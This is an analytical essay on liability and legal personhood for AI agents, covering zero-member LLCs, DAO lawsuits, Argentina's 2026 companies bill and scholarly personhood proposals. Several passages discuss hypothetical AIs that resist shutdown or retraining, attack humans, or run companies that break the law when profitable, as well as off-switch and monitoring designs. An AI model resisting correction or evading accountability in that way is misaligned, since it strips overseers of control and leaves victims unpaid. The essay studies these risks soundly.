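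The main argument for giving owners limited liability is that unlimited liability deters people from funding useful projects. Few people would invest $10,000 in a railway if they could lose their homes over its debts. Scherer (2016) traces companies' limited liability to a wish to encourage ambitious investment and new technology.

Arbel and colleagues make the same case for AI agents. They add that shielding owners would give people a reason to run agents through registered entities with known owners instead of anonymously. They also argue that when an owner had no practical way to prevent the harm, making the owner pay deters nothing and may be unfair. This last argument overlooks Shavell's point that liability also affects whether owners use an agent at all. For example, a delivery company that cannot make its agent safer could still hire a night manager instead of using the agent.

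The investment argument is also weaker for agents than it was for railways. The delivery company's shareholders already risk only what they paid for their shares. Limited liability for the agent would also protect the company itself. The company could get that protection today by putting the agent in a subsidiary, but AI personhood might make the protection cheaper.

In 2021 Alicia Lai, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed AI personhood as a way to reform injury law. She summarises her argument in *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies*, published in The Regulatory Review. She thinks strict liability stifles innovation because manufacturers pay however careful they were. In her view, negligence is no better for victims, because they can usually show that the AI caused the harm but cannot prove which human was at fault.

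She would therefore incorporate each AI system as a limited liability company and make it directly liable. The people behind it would have limited liability, but the company would have to carry insurance, and courts could pierce the veil if those people had done something egregiously wrong.

Lai's argument depends on "efficient errors", her term for mistakes worth tolerating. For example, an AI surgeon might sometimes harm a patient but still do better than human surgeons, or a system might have to try something that turns out badly to learn. She is right that the law should not aim for zero errors, but strict liability doesn't require that. A fully liable delivery company would still use its agent if the agent were worth more than the $150,000 a year that care and the remaining fires cost. Strict liability discourages worthwhile uses mainly when the benefits go to people who don't pay for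 them, such as competitors who learn from the company's mistakes.

Limited liability is a poor way to subsidise such uses because it rewards carelessness. With $1 million at stake, the delivery company passes $45,000 of expected harm a year to its neighbours if it takes care, and $180,000 if it does not. A government that wanted more companies to use agents could pay each of them $45,000 and leave them fully liable. Lai's compulsory insurance would remove much of this problem only if insurers could tell careful owners from careless ones.

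### Evidence from ordinary companies

No AI agent has had limited liability, so the conclusions about how its owner would behave come from theoretical models. Shavell assumed that owners weigh expected costs, and Zucca's conditions for developers are also theoretical. There is better evidence that ordinary companies take less care when the law protects their owners from liability.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested this in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel found that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5–9%, apparently by investing less in pollution controls rather than by producing more. This is a much smaller change than the model's all-or-nothing choice about the cut-off switch, perhaps partly because factory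 owners also have to worry about their reputations and regulators, as the owners of AI agents would.

There is also evidence that companies split up to avoid liability. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied American industries that exposed workers to long-term health risks. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred the motive from where small companies became more common, so this evidence is weaker than the taxi owners' behaviour.

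The claim that AI needs limited liability to attract investment has less support. Lai's summary contains no data on whether strict liability has slowed AI down. California made shareholders pay a proportional share of their companies' debts until 1931, and companies there still raised money, which suggests that investors will accept some personal liability.

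## Companies run by AI under existing law and Argentina's bill

An AI agent may be able to get a legal person's powers without becoming one, by controlling a company. Companies can already own property, sign contracts and appear in court, so the agent could do all of this in the company's name. Anyone the agent harmed could sue the company, but it might have little money and no owner.

### Bayern's company without members

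Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out how this might happen under American law in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later articles. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, can override most of the rules that state law would otherwise apply. The steps are:

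1. Ruth registers an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever an algorithm decides.
3. She transfers the algorithm and some money to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC would own the money and the software, and its operating agreement would require it to follow the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm would own nothing and have no rights.

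The weak point is Ruth's departure, because under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this, since the model statute lists the rules that members cannot change and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2019 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept an LLC that permanently lacked members. Delaware's statute is less helpful to Bayern, since an LLC there dissolves unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days.

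Bayern also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Even if a court accepted one, the LLC would have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company.

If the agent causes more harm than the LLC can pay for, Ruth does not owe the rest merely because she used to be a member, but she may owe it if she set the agent up carelessly.

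Ruth gains little by leaving. If she had stayed, she would have had the same limited liability and kept the profits, so Bayern's method is a poor way for a business to protect itself. The method is more worrying if the founder doesn't care about profits and only wants the agent to keep running. Once the founder has left, a court has no owner it could order to switch the agent off or, after piercing the veil, to pay.

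### LoPucki's warning about lenient states

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's method worked and thought it made AI considerably more dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled only by algorithms would be most successful at crime and terrorism, because the police would have no human to arrest.

LoPucki also doubted that any one government could stop companies run by AI. A company can move its registration to another state or country and remain the same legal person, with the same property and contracts. If New York banned LLCs without human members, Ruth's could move its registration somewhere that allowed them. States and countries that earn fees from registering companies have a reason to be lenient, and others usually recognise the companies registered there.

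A ban would also be hard to enforce, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies report this to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

If a company injured someone in New York, that state's injury law would generally apply wherever the company was registered, and a New York court could seize whatever it owned there. But American courts often follow the law of the place of registration when they decide whether to pierce the veil, which means holding the people behind a company liable for its debts. Registering elsewhere could therefore protect those people, even though the company itself would still be liable.

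### When code runs the business

The closest existing equivalents to companies run by AI are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. They run on code stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Token holders vote on changes, and the code carries out the results. DAOs are imperfect evidence about AI because humans still vote, but some of their founders also hoped that nobody would be legally responsible for them.

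The bZx DAO ran software for borrowing and trading cryptocurrency. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into revealing secret keys and stole about $55 million. Some users sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in California held that they had plausibly alleged that bZx was a general partnership and that people with voting tokens were its partners. A partner with even a small stake could in principle owe the users' entire loss.

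bZx's founders had handed control of the software to the DAO a few months before the theft. One of them had told users that regulators would then find there was nothing the founders could do, because they had given everything to the community. The DAO later took the name Ooki. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the founders and their original company $250,000. It also sued the DAO, delivering the papers through a chat box on the DAO's website.

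In June 2023, after nobody came to court to defend Ooki, a judge ruled that it was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the relevant statute, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. An undefended case is a weak precedent, but it shows that a regulator can sue an organisation that never registered as a legal entity.

In November 2024 another Californian judge let an investor's lawsuit go ahead against Lido, a DAO that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. The investor had lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms. The judge did not accept that Lido was merely autonomous software, because the complaint described an organisation that people ran. He ruled that the complaint adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the firms were partners in it. He dismissed the claims against the fourth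 firm because the complaint showed too little involvement on its part.

The bZx and Lido rulings both came before any trial, but using code to run the business did not protect the participants. Because they had not set up a company, the judges asked who had been carrying on the business together for profit. If someone launched an AI agent as a business without registering a company, several backers could likewise be partners, and a single backer would be personally liable for the business's debts.

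Wyoming offers DAOs the protection that bZx's token holders lacked. Since 2021, the state has let a DAO register as an LLC and leave its management to an algorithm. The DAO must have at least one member, and it dissolves if it does nothing for a year. A 2024 statute added a nonprofit form for organisations with at least 100 members, under which membership alone does not make someone liable for the organisation's debts. If bZx had been a Wyoming LLC, its users could normally have collected only what the DAO owned, but they could also have sued anyone whose own carelessness exposed the keys.

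### Argentina's automated company

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, existing law requires a company to have persons, either humans or juristic persons that humans represent. The new text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is labelled a draft, so the version before the Senate may differ in detail.

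The bill distinguishes between automated companies and decentralised companies, which news reports often confuse. An automated company is an ordinary company that uses AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no employees for its everyday work. Under article 14, it must declare this in its founding document and put "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

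Article 88 requires every company to have an administrator, who must be either a human or a juristic person that appoints one human to carry out the role. The administrator cannot delegate the job, and a juristic person shares liability for what its appointee does. A decentralised company cannot be an administrator, which prevents one company without human management from running another.

Suppose an automated company in Mendoza controls irrigation for local farms and has 20 million pesos. Its agent opens the wrong valve and does 100 million pesos of damage to a neighbour's vineyard. The company must pay for the damage, but the neighbour will get only 20 million from it. The shareholders generally lose no more than they agreed to put in.

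Under article 101, administrators owe damages only if they breach their duties carelessly or deliberately. If the administrator had ignored two earlier floods, the neighbour could claim the other 80 million from her. If she had supervised the agent properly, she would owe nothing, because the article rules out strict liability and does not make administrators guarantors of the company's debts.

The neighbour might also ask a court to pierce the veil. Article 3 lets courts do so when someone uses a company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of an intent to defraud. This test may be easier to satisfy than many American ones, but the article also requires courts to apply it restrictively. It is unclear whether underfunding an automated company would be enough.

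### The decentralised company

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company, the *Sociedad Descentralizada Autónoma Operativa*, modelled on DAOs. It runs wholly or partly according to a protocol, which is a set of technical and governance rules, and its members can hold their stakes as tokens. A company that uses such technology only to keep records does not qualify.

A decentralised company's legal representative must be human. The company must register the representative's name, and the representative acts for it when a human is needed. But representing a company is different from supervising it. The draft's general rules, including the one requiring an administrator, apply to this type of company only where they fit. If a court decided that the administrator requirement did not fit, no human would have a clear duty to supervise the protocol.

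A decentralised company's representative is also harder to hold liable than an automated company's administrator. Under articles 257 and 262, representatives are liable only for harm caused by intent, abuse of their powers, or a breach of the law, the company's rules or their instructions. If the irrigation business were a decentralised company and its representative carelessly ignored the earlier floods, the neighbour would have a much weaker claim against the representative. The neighbour could argue that carelessness is itself a breach of the law because Argentina's civil code forbids careless harm, but that reading would leave the list of grounds with little purpose.

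| | Automated company | Decentralised company |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be human? | The administrator, or the person a juristic administrator appoints | The legal representative |
| Whose assets answer for harm? | The company's | The company's, including for what the protocol does automatically |
| When does that human pay? | After a careless or deliberate breach of duty | After intent, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, rules or instructions |
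| Do the owners pay? | Generally only what they agreed to put in | Apparently only what they agreed to put in |
| Does the text require capital or insurance for this kind of company? | No | No |

Token holders' limited liability under the draft comes from the rules for simplified companies, which fill gaps in the section on decentralised companies. In return, token holders give up anonymity, because the protocol must let only identified people acquire or transfer stakes. A company that fails to ensure this can lose its registration.

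A victim could also win a lawsuit against a decentralised company whose money nobody can move. The company must dissolve if it permanently loses access to its protocol through no fault of its members. If the protocol controlled the company's cryptocurrency, that loss could leave creditors with nothing.

### The promoter and the AI's status

Under article 262, the promoter, who signs a decentralised company's founding document and gets it registered, is liable only for obligations taken on to set up and register the company. Once the company is registered, it takes over those that were legitimate, and the promoter no longer owes them to anyone outside it. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company needs a human promoter who answers without limit for its obligations at formation, but it introduces this as a human "on the hook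 for its debts", which is confusing because the promoter isn't liable for debts the company takes on later.

If a promoter signed a 2 million peso contract with a lawyer to form the irrigation company, the lawyer could pursue the promoter until registration and only the company afterwards. The promoter would never owe the flooded neighbour anything merely for being the promoter. The promoter also doesn't seem to have to be human, since article 261 requires only a "person", while article 260 expressly requires a human representative.

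The release covers only those setup obligations. If the promoter had also written the protocol and carelessly failed to limit how much water it could let out, the neighbour could still sue the promoter for that.

The bill also does not make AI a legal person. Article 3 gives legal personality to the company, and article 14 treats AI agents as the company's systems. An agent could therefore run most of the irrigation business, but the company would own the pumps. The agent could not own the company either, because article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business. This conflicts with Stanciuc's description of companies that AI agents could own, with no shareholders. Under the bill, a company could do without human shareholders only if another company held its shares.

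Articles 14 and 262 make the company liable, but they do not mention the AI's developer or exclude anyone else's liability, so the neighbour could still try to sue the developer under existing law. Argentina's civil code imposes strict liability for risky things and activities, and its consumer law can make a product's manufacturer and sellers jointly liable. Lawyers could dispute whether either law applies to an AI agent, but the bill does not rule out such claims.

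A developer or deployer could protect itself more effectively by putting the risky work in an automated company that it owns. It can already use subsidiaries this way, but the bill would let the subsidiary operate without staff. The bill would also require public registries to register a simplified company within 24 hours, which would make it easier to split one business among many thinly funded companies, much as New York's taxi owners did.

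### The argument in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that companies run by AI would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). His colleague Paula Taddei Farfán told the committee that the reform would make investment easier and cut regulatory costs, and that the state should stop assuming it knows better than business owners how to organise a business (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

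Sturzenegger's point about safety leaves open who would pay for accidents. Even if AI-run companies had no more accidents than other companies, victims could be worse off if AI-run companies held less money. They may well hold less, since a company without staff needs no payroll and perhaps no office.

Supporters also argued that Argentina was losing businesses to other countries. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a technology entrepreneur and lawyer, told senators in August that founders were leaving because the law in places like Delaware suited them better, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. LoPucki warned about this competition. It may be a good reason to make registration faster, but a country that competes by reducing what companies owe the people they harm leaves those people to bear the losses.

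The company lawyer Ricardo Nissen told the same hearing that the bill's only use was to free business owners from all liability. This is too strong, because owners who take part in a wrong can still be personally liable under article 3. His criticism better fits the bill's overall direction. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* notes that the bill would also abolish general partnerships, whose partners have unlimited liability.

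Daniel Bensusán, an opposition senator and the committee's vice-president, argued that nobody would answer for harm caused by AI companies. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports that his group planned to change this part of the bill. Taken literally, his claim is wrong, since both kinds of company would be liable with their own assets. But the draft would allow a victim to end up with nothing if the company had no assets and the human in charge had not been at fault.

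Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the bill had stalled and returned to committee on 11 August. About a week later, the government made a partial concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a human or juristic person responsible for them. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), she wanted the management to include at least one juristic person competent to control the automated systems.

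Bullrich's change may add less than it appears to, because the draft already required an administrator. Requiring the administrator to be competent would be new, and could make it easier to prove that an administrator who did not understand the agent was careless. But if liability still depended on fault, the change would not help the vineyard owner when a competent administrator had done everything properly. To close that gap, senators would have to make somebody pay regardless of fault, or require the company to hold enough capital or insurance.

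The bill faces other obstacles. On 20 August, the senate of Corrientes province, in its *Resolución Nº 14*, asked the province's national senators to seek changes to parts of the bill that it thought intruded on provincial powers, such as the rules for company registries. The lower house also has a separate bill on automated companies and DAOs, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, whose title includes "human responsibility".

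As of 20 August, the government's bill was still in the Senate committee, which planned further hearings. It does not appear to have become law since.

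## Proposals for limited AI personhood and their safeguards

An AI that runs a company uses the company's legal powers. Several scholars would instead give an AI only a few powers or duties of its own, such as managing a trust or owning money. Their aims differ, and some say little about who pays when the AI cannot.

### An AI as trustee

Lawrence Solum's 1992 article on AI personhood started with a modest case, an AI serving as a trustee. A trustee looks after property for others, such as money a parent has left to a child. Solum imagined the AI taking over the job in stages. At first, a human trustee uses a program for advice. Later, the program does most of the work and the human only approves it. Finally, someone setting up a trust asks why it needs a human trustee, since humans charge fees and sometimes steal.

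One objection was that an AI trustee could neither compensate the trust for a breach of duty nor be punished for it. Solum replied that insurance would let the trust recover its losses even if the AI owned nothing. He also replied that courts already convict companies, even though nobody can imprison a company. Punishing a company in effect punishes its owners, and he thought punishing an AI might also punish its owners.

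That reply works only if the owners lose something when a court fines the AI. If they had limited liability and had invested very little, the fine would barely affect them.

Solum also considered whether an AI could exercise judgment, since a trustee may have to depart from instructions when circumstances change. He suggested leaving the hard decisions to a human, but recognized that people might then call the human the real trustee. Progress in AI since 1992 has weakened the objection about judgment much more than the one about payment.

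### Software as a legal agent

*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, proposes that courts apply the law of agency to software, which does not require granting it personhood. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. Deals bind the principal if they fall within the authority the principal gave, or appeared to give, the agent.

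Courts more often treat software as a tool, and this can bind the user to whatever the software does. Suppose a hotel's booking software offers a €400 suite for €4. If the software is a tool, the hotel may have to honour the price. Under agency law, a guest who realised that no hotel would authorise such a price could not insist on it. The law on obvious mistakes often gives the same result, so applying agency law may bring little practical benefit.

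Agency law offers little protection from liability, because the principal pays. It leaves a gap, however, when an agent claims authority it lacks. A human agent who does this must normally compensate anyone who relied on the claim. Software that owns no property could not, so a supplier who dealt with it might have nobody to recover the loss from.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) aim to prevent a violent conflict between humans and future AI systems, rather than to compensate accident victims. They consider systems that can do most human work, plan over long periods and pursue goals that humans don't share. The company that owns such a system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has good reason to resist. Threatening it with further punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects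 to lose everything.

They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The payoffs below are illustrations, not theirs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans score one point more by attacking than by not attacking, whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and score 1, although both would score 3 if neither attacked.

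Salib and Goldstein would let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. If future trade were worth 5 points to each side, lasting peace would be worth 8, while attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth only 4.

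With these numbers, peace becomes the best response to peace, but attacking is still the best response to an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

The argument also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, under which even an AI that is better at everything may pay humans to do minor tasks because its own time is too valuable. This is plausible while computing power is scarce. If an AI could cheaply run another copy of itself for the minor tasks, it would have less reason to hire anyone.

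Owning property would also give an AI something to lose, so damages and fines could deter it as they deter companies. It would not settle whether the developer stays liable. Companies may have little reason to build an AI that keeps its own earnings. In the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discussed the paper, including whether companies could build such an AI profitably. If the developer took most of the earnings, the AI would have little to lose and little money to pay victims.

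### Choosing duties and rights separately

Leibo and colleagues would let legislatures choose which of the bundle of powers that make up personhood to give an AI. They compare this to property law, under which a person may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

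The basic requirement is "addressability", a reliable way to identify an agent and make it face consequences. Just as a company has a registered name and office, an AI agent could have an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, a digital key that shows which agent sent a message. This would help a victim find the right agent, but the victim's recovery would depend on what the court could seize, as it does when a ship is arrested.

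A more cautious design uses ordinary companies. Each AI would run an operating company with one stated purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. The argument is that lawmakers should prefer an arrangement humans can reverse, because nobody knows whether AI systems are or will become conscious, or how much harm they may do. The holding company could replace the AI or close the operating company. But parent companies commonly use subsidiaries to limit their losses, so victims would need either a guarantee from the holding company or proof that it had been careless.

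Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them any rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. Their main worry is AI "henchmen" that obey every instruction and, unlike human accomplices, do not fear prison.

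An agent with duties but no property could not pay damages, so the law would still need to impose consequences on the people who built or used it. But the duties could help a victim by giving a court a standard for judging the agent's conduct. A statute could then make the deployer responsible for any breach.

In its 2025 discussion paper, the UK Law Commission raised legal personality for AI as a radical option but did not recommend it. The Commission said that personality might fill liability gaps but might also protect developers from accountability, and it doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify granting it. Alexander and Caviola suggest trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale and abandoning any that work badly.

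### Who would pay

The table includes Alicia Lai's proposal to incorporate each AI system as an insured company, since it is more specific about money than most.

| Proposal | Who pays first? | Who pays the remainder? | Does the developer stay liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solum's AI trustee | The AI's insurer | Unclear; the trust may bear the loss | Not settled by the thought experiment |
| Chopra and White's legal agent | The principal, usually the user or operator | The principal | Yes, under existing law |
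| Salib and Goldstein's rights to contract, own and sue | The AI, from its own property | Left open | Yes, unless the law releases it |
| Leibo and colleagues' separable duties | The AI, from whatever a court can seize | Nobody, if the agent has no owner | Depends on the duties lawmakers choose |
| Operating and holding companies | The operating company | Nobody, unless the holding company gave a guarantee or was careless | Yes, under existing law |
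| O'Keefe and colleagues' duties without rights | The people or companies behind the AI | The same people or companies | Yes, if it breaks its own duties |
| Lai's insured company | The company and its insurer | Normally nobody | Only for egregious conduct |

Proposals that give an AI its own money tend to be the vaguest about what happens when that money runs out. The omission can be fixed, but a legislature that copied one of these proposals unchanged would leave judges to decide whether anyone owed the unpaid balance.

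### Hoel and Aguirre's opposing case

Hoel and Aguirre oppose giving AI the personhood of either a human or a company. They argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, they would not have the right kind of consciousness for human-like rights. They object to company-like personhood because, as Hoel (2026) puts it in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, rights exist to give their holder freedom from control, so giving them to an AI necessarily means losing some control over it.

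They also expect limited personhood to lead to broader rights. People see human qualities in AI systems more readily than in companies, and an AI can argue for its own rights. An AI can also be copied, so if AIs could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

The ease of copying AI agents is a strong objection to giving them votes, but a much weaker one to requiring them to pay compensation. Alexander and colleagues also stress that persons created by law and natural persons are separate legal categories, which suggests that one status need not lead to the other. But American companies gained constitutional rights without ever becoming natural persons, so it is reasonable to worry that limited AI personhood would lead to broader rights in the United States.

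An AI may not need a new legal status to begin gaining rights. Hoel and Aguirre warn about "machine corporations", companies with no humans running them, which would in practice give the AI a company's rights. In Markovic's summary, they argue that such a company faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

Suppose that fixing prices would earn a company $2 million and that regulators catch one offender in ten. A fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. If the company has only $5 million, its expected loss is at most $500,000. The managers of an ordinary company could also face prison, but that threat can be weak. When PG&E pleaded guilty over a wildfire, no individual was charged.

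Proving a machine corporation's intent could also be hard. The evidence might be spread across millions or billions of documents of AI reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read. But if prosecutors could read and search the records, they might learn more from them than from a manager who claims to have forgotten.

A draft Delaware bill would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that an AI agent could manage, at first as a test under state supervision. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that many of the records the company gave regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. That could make it harder for outsiders to notice a series of similar accidents. The draft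 has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but as of 19 November nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly.

Other opponents think AI personhood would mainly benefit today's companies. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights, and blames corporate rights for weakening workers, consumers and voters. On this view, robot rights could protect the current AI industry from legal accountability. This objection is strong against rights that companies could use as a defence, but weaker against O'Keefe's proposal, which adds duties and need not add any rights.

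### Whether an AI person could be switched off

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, have warned that giving AIs rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law would still allow a shutdown.

They think the problem does not arise for AIs with the status of a company, because a state can dissolve any company it has created. Dissolving a company ends its power to own property and make contracts, but the AI that ran it could keep operating until somebody cut off its servers, so a court would need to order that as well.

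Most of their paper concerns a harder case, a future AI that the law recognises as a natural person with a right to continue existing. They do not think today's language models would qualify. Their argument depends on the difference between a kill-switch, which deletes the AI, and an off-switch, which suspends it. If engineers save the AI's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its current state, they can restart it later. Suspension would then restrict the AI's liberty without ending its existence, much as quarantine restricts a person's.

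The procedure they sketch for a dangerous AI has four steps:

1. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a person, detects the danger and suspends the system at once.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case.
3. A representative, whom the suspended AI may have chosen in advance, argues on its behalf.
4. If the board extends the suspension, it reviews the decision at regular intervals, and the government may have to justify keeping the AI off.

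American courts already decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing that person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. Allowing an AI to be suspended before its hearing answers the most obvious objection, that a dangerous AI could do harm while the case was being argued.

The later reviews are a bigger problem. Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion. If the government could not prove that a suspended AI was still dangerous, it might have to restart the system without proof that it was safe. Suspending one copy would also not stop copies elsewhere.

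They add that an AI would have less reason to resist being switched off if the law guaranteed that it could be restarted. Salib and Goldstein doubt this kind of guarantee. They argue that humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring an AI's right not to be shut down as AI becomes more capable, and that such a right helps one side only at the other's expense. The two groups disagree partly about whether an AI would trust courts to protect it when humans had strong reasons not to protect it.

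Suspension also hurts victims if the agent still owes them damages, because it earns nothing while switched off. A court might prefer to keep such an agent running under supervision.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

A minimum capital rule deals with agents that start with too little money. If the law required the delivery company to put $1 million into the agent that charges its vans, the company could do so on Monday and have the agent pay it a $900,000 "management fee" on Friday. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to lock the money in a separate account or forbid payments to the owner that take the balance below the minimum. They would also need several minimums, because $1 million is far too much for an agent that books haircuts and too little for one that can burn down a depot. An owner could also spread one business across many agents, which is why Zucca would add together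 the liability of all agents under common control.

Insurance can cover losses much larger than the agent's capital. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses it for self-driving cars, without making the car a legal person. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out what went wrong with the software.

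An owner can undermine an insurance requirement by letting the policy lapse or by buying one with a low limit. Personhood could also give insurers a reason to refuse claims, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured person causes deliberately. If an agent defrauds somebody today, its deployer may be able to say that the fraud was unintended. If the agent were the insured person, the insurer could argue that the fraud was deliberate and refuse to pay. A statute would have to make insurers pay victims regardless, and a public fund could compensate victims of uninsured agents, as funds in many countries do for victims of uninsured drivers.

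### Registers and human representatives

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want a national register that gives each agent an identifier, like a number plate, linking it to a human supervisor. Such a register helps when a victim cannot tell whose agent caused the harm.

Number plates work partly because a car is a single object, but an agent could start 50 copies of itself for one afternoon. If they all used its registration, a deposit meant for one agent would have to cover 51. Requiring a separate registration for each copy would fill the register with agents that no longer existed. The simplest solution would be to make whoever registered the first agent responsible for all its copies.

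Dishonest operators would not register their agents. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that international standards against money laundering could cut machine corporations off from banks. Governments could cut unregistered agents off in the same way, though that would not stop an agent that traded only in cryptocurrency.

A named human representative would give the courts somebody to summon and, if necessary, punish. Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have an identifiable person who genuinely controls it and answers for its actions. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play this role.

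Companies have had nominal directors for decades. In the late 1990s, a review for the British government estimated that the residents of Sark, a Channel island with fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 company directorships, too many to supervise properly. An AI agent's representative could be just as nominal, or could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had no power to change.

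A court could test whether a representative had real control by asking whether they could see the agent's accounts, refuse its transactions and switch it off. If the representative lacked these powers, the law could hold whoever appointed them liable as well. Even a representative with real control could rarely pay for a fire that caused $10 million in damage, so this safeguard cannot replace insurance.

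### Developer liability and penalties for the AI

Making the developer liable for whatever the agent and its insurer cannot pay would cover the remaining losses and preserve the developer's incentive to fix the model. That incentive matters most when thousands of agents share a defect.

Developers could try to avoid this liability by releasing models through a subsidiary with few assets, requiring deployers to reimburse them for any damages, or arguing that a deployer's changes to the model caused the harm. Legislators could extend liability to parent companies, void reimbursement clauses, and make developers prove that the deployer's changes were to blame. These measures would still work poorly against a small developer that gave its model away and had no money to pay damages, and requiring it to buy insurance might stop it from releasing the model at all.

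Penalties for the AI itself, such as fines or a ban on renting servers, can deter only an agent that has goals of its own and something to lose. Fines can also reduce what victims recover. If an agent has $1 million and a regulator takes $800,000, its victims can collect only $200,000. Legislatures should give victims' claims priority over fines. The agent might also move its money to another agent before the judgment, so courts would need the power to freeze its accounts early.

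Identity is a harder problem. Alexander and Simon point out that a language model runs as a vast number of short-lived, overlapping instances, which lack the continuing identity that accountability requires. If a court barred one agent from renting servers, its deployer could quickly start another from the same weights. The ban would have little effect on the deployer unless it applied to the deployer too.

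## Laws that ban AI personhood or the defence that the AI acted alone

Some American states banned AI personhood while scholars were designing limited forms of it. By September 2026 four states had enacted bans, and legislators in 12 states had introduced them since 2022, by Alexander and Caviola's count. California instead barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, and other bills would make developers directly liable. These measures differ greatly in how much they help people harmed by an AI agent.

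### Statutes that deny personhood

Idaho enacted the first ban in 2022, though AI was almost incidental to it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the law's history through its committee hearings. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared legal rights for animals. Asked for examples of harm in other states, she mentioned an orangutan that had moved to Florida, probably Sandra, and a planned robot brothel in Texas. She knew of no attempts to grant personhood to nonhumans in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

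Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exceptions, so it might have covered human beings and companies. The final text, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), narrows "animals" to nonhuman animals and protects the kinds of legal entity that Idaho already recognised. Its two sentences don't mention liability.

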